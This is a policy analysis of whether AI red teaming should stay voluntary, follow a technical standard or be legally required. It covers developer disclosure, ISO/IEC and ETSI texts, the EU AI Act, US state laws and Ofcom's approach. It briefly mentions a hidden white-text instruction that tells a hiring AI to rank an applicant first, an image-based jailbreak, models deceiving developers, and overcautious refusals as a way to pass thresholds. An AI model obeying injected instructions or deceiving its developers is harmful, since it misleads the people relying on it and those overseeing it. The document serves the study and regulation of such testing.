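### What developers choose to disclose

The main objection to voluntary practice is that buyers cannot see the quality of the testing. OWASP's questions help the airline when it hires a vendor, but the airline did not hire the people who tested the underlying model. It has to rely on what the developer tells it, and the developer has an interest in making its own tests look good.

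Wang and colleagues checked what the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House had published by the end of 2024. They found evidence of internal red teaming at seven companies and external red teaming at eight. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the kinds of risk in the red teaming commitment. By contrast, all 16 had published information about what their models could do.

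These figures measure disclosure and may understate how much testing took place. The companies had promised to report on the adversarial testing they used to decide whether a model was fit for release, but the red-teaming commitment itself did not require them to publish anything. Microsoft received only one of three points, although its red team had carried out dozens of operations. Still, a customer who relied on public documents would have had trouble telling Microsoft apart from a company that had done very little testing.

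Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that 12 of 13 developers published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at launch. Five named the outsiders they engaged to evaluate risks. Only IBM gave enough detail for others to repeat its risk evaluation. These counts include every kind of risk evaluation, not just red teaming. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers report less on risk because good ability results help to sell a model, while reports of risk may invite lawsuits.

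The average score in their index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Changes in the scoring may explain part of this fall, since more than half of the indicators were new and some old ones had become stricter. More worryingly, only seven companies agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 14 the year before.

The best voluntary disclosure is much better than the average. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that Anthropic's system cards cover red teaming extensively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how OpenAI showed outside reviewers early drafts of its risk assessment for an open model, gpt-oss, and how Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable without the full document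 being published. However, such reviews mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and deception by models, so the airline would learn little from them about invented refund rules.

More recent grades are just as uneven. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published grades for nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Three received a B+ or B- for sharing information, and the other six received a D+ or worse. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied external testing. The grades are the opinions of seven experts who read public documents and companies' survey answers, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that they do not come from an independent audit.

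Companies can also withdraw their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the same experts said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. Those commitments were not about red teaming, but a company could abandon a voluntary promise to red-team in the same way.

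### Whether contracts, insurers and reputation are enough

Supporters of voluntary practice reply that the airline does not have to rely on public documents. Its contract can require the supplier to hand over a red-team report with every update, give the airline's own testers access, and pay for losses from faults the supplier knew about. An insurer could charge less if the airline hired a vendor that met OWASP's criteria. A supplier whose chatbot made the news for helping a stalker would also lose other customers.

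There is some evidence that business customers have this effect. Wan and colleagues found that the three most open developers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. But Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39, and one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms with business customers. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where they found it lacking. They did not study insurance, so the argument about insurers rests on insurers' incentives.

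Contracts also protect the people who sign them. The airline can negotiate over vouchers because it loses money on them, but the passenger whose flight number leaks has no say in the airline's contract with its supplier. She can sue afterwards, if she finds out how the stalker found her. Voluntary practice therefore works best for harms that fall on a buyer with bargaining power, and relies on the courts for many of the others.

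Several findings would further weaken the case for voluntary red teaming. If most serious incidents turned out to involve well-known attacks that the developer had never tried, how quickly new attacks appear would be a weak reason to have no rule. If large customers rarely asked for red-team results, or signed anyway when a supplier refused to share them, contracts could not make up for the lack of a rule. If developers legally required to red team kept finding as many new kinds of failure as before, there would be less reason to fear that rules end unscripted testing. The case would be stronger if products began to pass a required test but independent testers could still break them as easily as before.

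## The case for a common technical standard

A contract that requires a supplier to provide a red-team report protects the airline only if both sides know what the report contains. Suppose the airline asks three suppliers for one. The first counts failed prompts, and the second counts failed conversations. The third reports no failures, but its testers had only one afternoon and could not see the chatbot's hidden instructions. Even if all three suppliers are honest, the airline cannot use these reports to rank them.

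Supporters of a common technical standard want to solve this problem first. With shared terms, a minimum set of steps and a common form of report, a buyer, a regulator or a court deciding whether the airline was careless could tell a serious exercise from a token one. Without these, supporters argue, nobody has defined what a contract or law requires when it calls for red teaming. Even Microsoft's red team, which values its freedom to improvise, raised the question of how to standardise the practice.

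### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the world's technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, which send experts to committees. The two organisations run a joint committee on AI, called SC 42. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended its meeting in Singapore in April 2026, including delegations from the United States and China.

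A full international standard needs agreement at several stages. Once the committee has accepted a proposal and registered the project, a working group writes a draft, which the committee studies and tries to reach consensus on. The text then goes to ISO's member bodies as a draft international standard, and at least 75% of those voting must approve it. They vote again on the final draft under the same rule, as ISO (2026) explains in its monthly list of projects.

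ISO publishes a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or when agreement on a full standard seems possible later but not yet. The committee's members vote on it, without the two wider ballots. It therefore represents agreement among fewer people on a less settled subject. DIN lists ISO/IEC's published specification on AI testing under "Pre-standard" in its catalogue.

ISO and IEC have also been aligning their procedures. Rossi (2026) told committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that one common rulebook would replace the separate ISO, IEC and joint-committee supplements on 5 October 2026.

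### The red-teaming specification, still in preparation

The text that bears most directly on the question is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a technical specification on red teaming with the number TS 42119-7. Its scope has five parts:

- definitions and terms for red teaming AI;
- how to identify risks, objectives and routes of attack, and when red teaming is suitable;
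- methods for planning and carrying out an exercise;
- procedures for documenting and reporting what testers find;
- recommendations for fitting red teaming into the life of an AI system.

The methods are to follow ISO/IEC 29119, an older series on software testing, "as appropriate". That series separates three levels of work. At the airline, the board would set a general policy on testing, a test manager would plan the two weeks and assign the testers, and the testers would run their attacks and record the results. The series also has templates for each level's documents. A red team that used them would leave a plan and a log that an outsider could follow, which many red teams now fail to do.

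The specification is meant for every type of AI system. This is ambitious, because most experience of AI red teaming comes from chatbots and similar products. Nobody can jailbreak a program that only takes in an airline's booking figures and predicts how many passengers will miss a flight, for example. CSET notes that some forms of red teaming do not apply to other kinds of model or have not been tried on them.

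The scope also covers only guidance and recommendations. In ISO documents, a requirement is something a company must do to claim it meets the document, while a recommendation is advice. If the final text keeps to its scope, the airline could follow it closely but would have no firm requirements to show it had met, and a certifier would have little to check. This may disappoint people who want a standard to set minimum steps.

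ISO and IEC have not yet published their specification for AI red teaming. They registered the project on 15 April 2025. In late August 2026, DIN still listed it as an approved work item, which means that its draft had not yet reached the committee stage. It is also not among the committee drafts that ISO registered in July 2026. A company that claims today to red-team "to the ISO standard" therefore cannot mean this document.

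### The published overview and the part on chatbots

The confusion is understandable because a related document is already on sale. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and its introduction lists the red-teaming part as though it existed. National bodies voted on the final draft of TS 42119-2 between June and August 2025, and ISO/IEC published it that November.

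The overview applies the software-testing series to AI and bases the choice of tests on risk. If the risk is that the chatbot invents a refund rule, the airline would first ask what could cause this, then choose tests to match. It might check whether the fare rules fed to the model are complete and current, measure how often the model answers wrongly, and finally test the whole chatbot with the booking system attached. The overview also describes special tests for data and for models, and ways to measure how much of a system the tests have covered. An annex works through a sample risk assessment.

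All this would help the airline organise its testing, but the table of contents has no heading for red teaming. A manager who bought the 34-page document, which DIN sells for €182 or more, would learn how to choose and record tests but would still need advice on how to attack the chatbot. OWASP's guide for buyers of red teaming is free.

Singapore has proposed a further part of the ISO/IEC series on testing AI, covering systems that take text and return text, which include most customer-service chatbots. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* (TS 42119-8) calls methods of assessment "fragmented" and says that industry, including model developers, increasingly asks for standard ones. The part would cover both red teaming and benchmarks and explain what each is good for. It would build on Singapore's official guidance, which includes the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing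 applications that use language models.

IDM reports that the Singaporean agency behind this part calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, which overstates its current status. ISO/IEC still listed it as an approved work item in June 2026. It will be a technical specification rather than a full standard, and it relies on the red-teaming part, which is also unfinished.

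The two parts seem to cover different activities. The Singaporean proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that material from the model's answers. The red-teaming part has no such limit in its scope. At present, a tester who slipped false fare rules into the chatbot's training data might be red teaming under only one part, though the committee may reconcile the two before publication.

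### What other official texts specify

Europe already has a full standard on the security of AI. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223 on 15 January 2026, after a vote by national standards organisations. It grew out of an earlier technical specification, TS 104 223, which shows that a specification can later become a full standard. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) notes that EN 304 223 carries more weight as a European Standard.

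EN 304 223 contains 13 principles spread over five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It applies to systems that use deep neural networks and addresses the companies that build, connect and operate them, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* reads the standard as requiring a security test before release and another by the operator before deployment, and as encouraging the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells access to such testers, so it has a reason to stress their use.

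If HackerOne's reading is right, the double test suits the airline well, because only the operator's test can reveal the voucher trick. But EN 304 223 covers security, and there is no security breach when an honest customer is given a false refund rule. An airline could meet a security standard and still end up in Air Canada's position.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 generative AI profile, a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk, includes red teaming among its suggested actions. The profile distinguishes exercises by who takes part: members of the public, experts in a field, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI model. NIST has since begun to prepare early drafts on testing and validation that it can pass to standards bodies. Its 2026 guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models, which are much easier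 to standardise than red teaming in which people improvise their attacks.

An international network of government AI institutes shows the same preference. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which is meant to complement NIST AI 800-2. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guide covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities, as well as what they should log. Little of this is specific to red teaming, although the advice on logs would help a red team.

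Japan's AI Safety Institute has published the closest thing to a manual. Its 2024 red-teaming guide takes an organisation through planning, attack and reporting for systems built on language models. The airline's test manager could use it now, but it is official advice from one country and has not been through an international vote.

| Text | Status | What it covers | Does it fix a method? | Does it set a pass mark? |
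|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published technical specification, 2025 | AI systems and their parts | In outline; the choice of tests depends on risk | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In preparation | All types of AI system | Planned, as guidance | None in its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In preparation | Text-to-text generative systems | Planned, without minimum numbers | None planned |
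| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, 2026 | Security of systems with deep neural networks | Requires tests, on HackerOne's reading, but leaves the attacks open | No |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary guidance, 2024 | Generative AI | No; it suggests actions | No |
| Japan's red-teaming guide | Official guidance, 2024 | Systems built on language models | Yes, as advice | No |
| Guide by the network of AI institutes | Shared good practice, 2026 | Evaluation of advanced AI in general | Partly, mainly for benchmarks | No |

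### From vocabulary to thresholds

"Standardising red teaming" can mean fixing the vocabulary, the process, the report or the threshold for passing. A person can support one of these and oppose another without contradiction. Agreement is greatest on the vocabulary and decreases in the order listed.

Hardly anyone objects to a common vocabulary. The World Economic Forum asked for one in 2023, and the scope of ISO/IEC's part on red teaming lists definitions first. But people still disagree about what "red teaming" means. Most participants at CSET's workshop thought it involves adversarial methods, but CSET reports that some testers and researchers disagree, because the term now also covers safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. A committee can settle this by choosing a definition, and most people would probably accept either one if it ended the argument.

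There is agreement on the outline of the process. Testers should work out the risks, plan the exercise, attack the system, record what happened and test again after repairs. It is harder to agree on how much of each is enough. Singapore's proposers say their part will describe aims in words and will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Without a minimum, three testers could all claim to have followed the same process yet have very different chances of finding a flaw. If a trick works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time, one who tries it twenty times will miss it about 36% of the time, and one who tries it sixty times will miss it about 5% of the time.

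Everybody wants some kind of report, but they disagree about who may read which parts. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in a paper that AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test but hold back dangerous material, such as insights into jailbreaks. Under that approach, the airline's insurer would learn that a trick produced a voucher in three runs out of twenty, but not how the trick worked. This is sensible because fraudsters could use a published trick, but it also prevents the insurer from replaying the attack, which is how OWASP tells buyers to check a vendor's findings. A standard could address this with two versions of the report, one for the public and one for people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

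None of the texts in the table contains a general pass mark for red teaming, although Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that red teaming needs thresholds from outside the company. A general pass mark is hard to set because the right threshold depends on the harm. Losing a €100 voucher in three runs out of twenty may be tolerable for a week, while giving a stalker a flight number in one run out of a thousand may not be. A rule that "no more than 5% of attacks may succeed" would be too strict for the first case and far too lax for the second. It would also give testers a reason to pad the total with weak attacks.

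### What CSET's workshop recommended

The recommendations from CSET's workshop mostly concern process and reporting, in the middle of this range. CSET wants people to standardise red teaming, or at least to state clearly what an exercise is meant to measure. If the aim is to test a model's safeguards, for instance, testers could routinely attack a version without safeguards as well. Suppose the unprotected chatbot issues a voucher in ten runs out of twenty and the protected one does so in nine. The safeguards then do almost nothing, but a tester who saw only the second figure would not know this.

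CSET also suggests measuring how much a prompt has to change before it gets past a new version's defences. One way to do this would be edit distance, which counts the characters or words that differ between two texts. Edit distance is easy to calculate, but it would be more useful for grouping similar successful prompts than for judging how hard an attack was. A fraudster can paste in two pages of nonsense in a second, but he may need a week to find the one word that gets past the chatbot's defences.

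Such measures are meant to let people compare how well different systems were red-teamed. CSET distinguishes this from whether the systems are safe. People often take "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise about the result, when it is only a commitment to run a test.

CSET recommends testing whole systems where possible, along with the other services they exchange data with, and repeating the tests regularly. It suggests releasing a product to a small group first, so that red teamers learn how real customers behave. It also raises the possibility of reversing the usual instructions, so that a company defines the few things a system may do and testers try to push it beyond them. This would suit the airline, which could never list everything its chatbot must not say but could easily list what it may do: answer questions about fares, look up the customer's own booking and issue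 vouchers of up to €100.

Participants from universities, government and companies all wanted more openness about testing. CSET accepts that firms have fair reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers. It asks them to disclose enough for outsiders to assess an exercise, and it wants a respected body such as NIST to collect and publish good practice, or at least to keep bringing people together to agree on it. It also considers liability for harm, which might push companies to test more thoroughly. But the harm from a chatbot's output is hard to quantify, and fear of lawsuits would not necessarily make companies more open. Rules about particular harms, such as sexual images of children, might be easier to pass than general ones.

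NIST and the network of institutes have since published guidance that partly meets the workshop's request for a list of good practice. The guidance covers benchmarks most fully, but the participants' complaint was about red teaming.

### Would a standard freeze the practice?

Red teaming of chatbots is only a few years old, and standards committees work slowly. Critics fear that a standard would lock in the methods in use when it was written, and that companies would then test for outdated attacks and consider that sufficient. Singapore's proposal, for example, covers only systems that take in text and return text. Microsoft's testers got past a model's refusals by writing their instructions across a picture, and that model would fall outside the proposal's scope. The airline's chatbot may well accept photographs of boarding passes by the time the specification is published.

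Supporters reply that a standard can specify the testing process without specifying the attacks. The software-testing series that ISO/IEC is building on already allows both scripted and unscripted testing. A red-teaming standard could require a written threat model, a log of every attempt and a second round of testing after repairs, without naming any jailbreaks. It could also require testers to spend a third of their time on attacks that do not appear in the previous report. Such a rule would go out of date slowly because it requires testers to look for new attacks.

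This answers the fear that a standard would freeze red-teaming methods, but it weakens the original argument for having one. A looser process is easier to follow badly. Six junior employees with one afternoon could write a threat model, keep a log and run a second round, and so satisfy the same clauses as six experienced outsiders with a month. Both reports would cite the same ISO standard, and the airline still couldn't tell from that which test was more thorough.

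The other complaint is that large developers have too much influence over the rules. They can afford to send staff to years of meetings, which a passengers' association usually cannot. Companies also have the knowledge that committees need, so their influence is hard to avoid even when nobody abuses it. The missing numbers in Singapore's proposal do not prove that industry captured the process. A developer that wanted an easy standard might have preferred to leave them out, but so could an honest expert who thought that no single number fits both vouchers and flight numbers.

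Supporters can reply that national bodies, not companies, vote in ISO, and that a government agency in Singapore is responsible for the part on chatbots. This protects against one firm writing the text alone. It protects less well against an interest the whole industry shares, because members can vote down a weak draft but cannot easily use a vote to add a requirement that nobody at the meeting has proposed.

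The case for a common standard is strongest when the standard covers what red-team reports must disclose. It could require every report to state who the testers were and who paid them, what access they had, how many hours they worked, how often they tried each attack, what succeeded and what remains unrepaired. These requirements would leave testers free to change their methods. They would also help readers recognise a token exercise, because the report would have to disclose, for example, that six employees spent one afternoon testing and tried each prompt once. The airline would still have to decide whether the testing was enough, but it could compare its three suppliers, and an insurer could set a price. Companies would have less room to write such a standard in their own favour, because a list of required facts is harder to weaken than a phrase such as "appropriate testing".

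A supplier with something to hide would not use a voluntary standard. A large buyer or a legislature can overcome this problem by adopting the standard, as happened with ETSI's EN 303 645, which covers the security of internet-connected consumer devices. IDM reports that since 4 March 2026 Australia has required manufacturers and suppliers of such devices to meet rules based on it. The EU plans to use harmonised standards in a similar way under its AI Act, by treating compliance with one as evidence of obeying the law.

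## The case for a legal duty to red-team

People who want legislatures to require red-teaming argue mainly that developers do not pay for all the harm their products cause. Suppose a thorough test of the airline's chatbot costs €70,000. On average, it would save the airline €20,000 in stolen vouchers and prevent €150,000 in harm to passengers, most of whom would never learn that the chatbot had given a stalker their flight number. Skipping the test would leave the airline €50,000 better off, but the airline and its passengers together €100,000 worse off.

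Lawsuits could make the airline pay some of that cost, but only when a passenger can trace the harm to the leak, and compensation paid two years later does not undo an assault. Supporters of a legal duty therefore want the testing done before release.

Supporters of a legal duty also argue that competition discourages testing. If two developers finish similar models at the same time and only one spends a month testing, the other may sign up customers first. A duty that applies to both would remove most of the advantage of skipping the test.

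These arguments support some kind of duty, but a legislature still has to choose whether to make developers test, disclose their tests, or reach a certain level of safety. Existing laws contain examples of all three, which differ a good deal in how much they would change a careless developer's behaviour.

### What the 2023 US order required

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to creating a US federal duty to red-team. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broad models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

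Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected their models from theft. Until NIST had written guidelines, they also had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves. After that, they were to report how their models performed in tests based on the guidelines and what they had done to improve the results.

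The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) interpreted the order as requiring red teaming as well as reporting. That reading seems too strong for the interim rule, since a company that had done no red teaming would have had no results to hand over. It fits the later rule better, because a company cannot easily report a model's performance in a test it never ran. Under either rule, the order set no pass mark and did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly.

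The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden could therefore act without a new vote in Congress, but his successor could also undo the duty alone. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he called the requirement to submit safety tests to the government overly burdensome. Developers could still red-team and follow NIST's guidance, but they no longer had to tell the government what they found.

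Trump signed a new order on AI testing in June 2026, after Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order sets up government testing of advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily, so a developer that has tested for only two days can decline. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance", which would require a company to get permission before a release.

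### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing by providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class of most capable models. They must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission can also add a model that used fewer.

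Annex XI requires the provider to document how it evaluated the model, including the results, criteria and measures it used. "Where applicable", the provider must also describe in detail its arrangements for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming. A provider could hardly claim that this requirement does not apply, since Article 55 makes the testing compulsory.

The provider keeps the file, and the EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. A company that builds on the model, like the airline, receives separate documents about the model's abilities and limits. The airline therefore cannot use the Act to obtain its supplier's red-team report and would still have to negotiate for it in its contract.

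Article 55 does not specify how long the testing must last, how many attacks to try or whether outsiders must take part. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, does cover outside testing. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise that qualified, independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, will assess their most capable models. A signatory can do without the outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model with a known, acceptable level of risk, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it gives developers in a hurry a reason not to search hard.

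These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for red teaming, because it lets the Commission check a provider's claim that a test found nothing.

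How often it will use this power is unclear. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the written policies of seven countries and the EU but do not measure their effects. They find that the Act gives risk controls a clear legal basis, but depends in practice on institutions with enough capacity and on technical standards that are still incomplete.

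Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It doesn't mention red teaming, but it does require these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If the airline buys a program that ranks applicants for pilot jobs, and one applicant adds a line in white text on a white page telling the program to rank him first, the program should withstand this. Red teaming would be an obvious way to check. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses the tests.

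Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the Act's main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article covers the airline's chatbot. Customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying model, which must look for dangers on the scale of public health or security. The airline must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require anyone to check whether the machine gives flight numbers to stalkers.

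### California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The law's main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million.

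Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists some of the contents: how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects the model from theft and how it responds to serious incidents. The company must update the framework at least once a year. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report on its risk assessments. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill notes that the company must disclose in this report whether it used third parties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

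New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended to follow California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the two laws as a common template that Illinois copied. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), California and New York require companies to assess risks and disclose how they manage them.

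Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as a cyberattack that no human supervises or expert help with a biological weapon. In its framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess these risks and to check whether its safeguards work. In its transparency report, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

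From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes this as the main difference from the other two laws and the first such requirement in any state. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

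None of the three laws explicitly requires red teaming. A developer would find it hard to assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack without trying to make it do so, but the laws let the developer choose the method and the amount of effort. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's duties on frameworks and reports, but does not have to prompt the model. These laws are close to what an expert workshop for the UK government recommended in 2023. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's conclusion that any mandate should focus on a company's whole system for managing risk, not on one method.

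| Law | Does it require adversarial testing? | Who sees the results? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | It required companies to report results | The federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | The AI Office, on request | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No; it requires robust and secure systems | Mainly regulators, on request | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
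| California SB 53 | No | The public, in summary | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The public, in summary | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No; it requires a yearly audit | The public, in summary, with a redacted audit report | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Ofcom's middle course

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has considered red teaming for more everyday harms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, social media platforms and search engines must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content or content harmful to children, including through generative AI features. The Act does not specify how they should assess it. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) examines whether Ofcom should recommend red teaming as one of the methods.

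Ofcom's paper is not formal guidance and imposes no requirements, but Ofcom says it may add red teaming to its codes of practice once it knows more about the costs and the effects on privacy and free expression. A recommendation in a code would be stronger than ordinary advice but weaker than a direct order, because a platform that follows the code counts as having met the duty, while one that uses another method has to show that it works equally well.

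Ofcom recommends ten good practices, two of which go further than the American state laws. It says companies should decide before testing what result would make a model unsafe for each kind of harm, and should be prepared to cancel a launch if no safeguard can fix the problem. Experts also told Ofcom that companies sometimes skip fixes because they are eager to launch, which a law requiring only red teaming would not prevent.

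### One developer under three duties

Suppose a developer large enough to come under all these laws has a new model ready for sale. Four employees attack the model for two days, trying 40 tricks 20 times each, and find nothing. But one of those tricks works about once in every 200 attempts, and when it works, the model helps plan an attack on a water company's computers. With only 20 attempts at that trick, the team had about a 90% chance of missing it.

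If the law only requires developers to red-team before release, this developer has complied. Article 55 is somewhat harder to satisfy, since the Commission could argue that two days of work by four employees does not reflect the state of the art. But the Act sets no minimum number of days, so the Commission would have to build its case from what other developers do. A legislature could set a minimum of, say, 20 days. That would improve the test, but many developers would stop on day 20, even if their models needed 60.

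A duty to disclose would require the developer to publish something about the test. Under the Illinois law, the developer could truthfully report that its employees carried out adversarial testing, that they found no catastrophic risk, and that no outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a summary that omits the test's two-day length might well comply. If the law also required the number of hours, testers and attempts, a careful customer would notice how limited the test was and could choose another supplier. The people who drink the water have no contract to cancel, so disclosure alone does less for them than for customers, even though supporters wanted a legal duty to protect people like them.

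Under a duty to reach a result, how long the developer tested matters very little. Suppose the law forbids the sale of a model that gives this kind of help, and the regulator's own testers try the trick 600 times. They have about a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it does, the developer is in breach, even though it reported its own test honestly. A developer that expects such a check has a good reason to test for longer than two days.

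However, such a law needs a pass mark, and the right one depends on the harm. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security, so someone still has to decide what counts as appropriate. A strict threshold can also do damage, because the easiest way to pass may be to build a model that refuses every question about water systems, including questions from the engineers who protect them.

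Legislatures can combine these duties, and the EU partly does. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, keep a written record, reduce the risks and, if the Commission chooses, accept a second test by someone else. The second test is the most serious threat to the developer who tests for only two days. That threat would be stronger if the record had to state the hours spent and the number of attempts, because the Commission could then identify the least thorough tests and repeat those first.

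### Empty compliance

Critics expect many companies to do the least that the law allows. Under the Illinois audit, for example, if a developer's framework promises two days of testing before each release and it tests for that long, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer kept its promise. The auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's policies, but only to help it comply with the law.

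A company can test its AI system well and still fix the problems poorly. Ofcom cites research on chatbots from OpenAI and Google by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Five months after the two companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, the chatbots were producing false stories at the same rate as before. A duty to test would not have changed this result, though NewsGuard was not studying a legal duty.

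Supporters reply that these are arguments for a better duty. A law can require developers to repair serious faults and test again, and a regulator can judge the quality of the work itself as well as the records. This is a good reply if the regulator has people who can attack a model well. Otherwise the regulator will mostly read documents, in which a developer can make a two-day test look fairly impressive.

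A duty could also make companies less willing to look for faults, because a written finding may become evidence against them. The Illinois law deals with part of this problem. If a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must report it within 72 hours, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. A red team can therefore try to make the model deceive people without creating a reportable incident each time it succeeds. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. But it does not protect the findings from a court, so a company's lawyers may still prefer a short test with few notes.

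### The cost to small firms

Ofcom estimated the work involved in a first exercise, using the example of a large social media service that wants to add a chatbot and tests whether it will produce content that encourages eating disorders. Twelve people write and run 10,000 prompts, analyse the answers and draft a report, which takes 143 working days in total. At €500 a day, that comes to about €71,500, excluding computing costs and any fixes. This covers only one kind of harm, although Ofcom expects later exercises to be cheaper.

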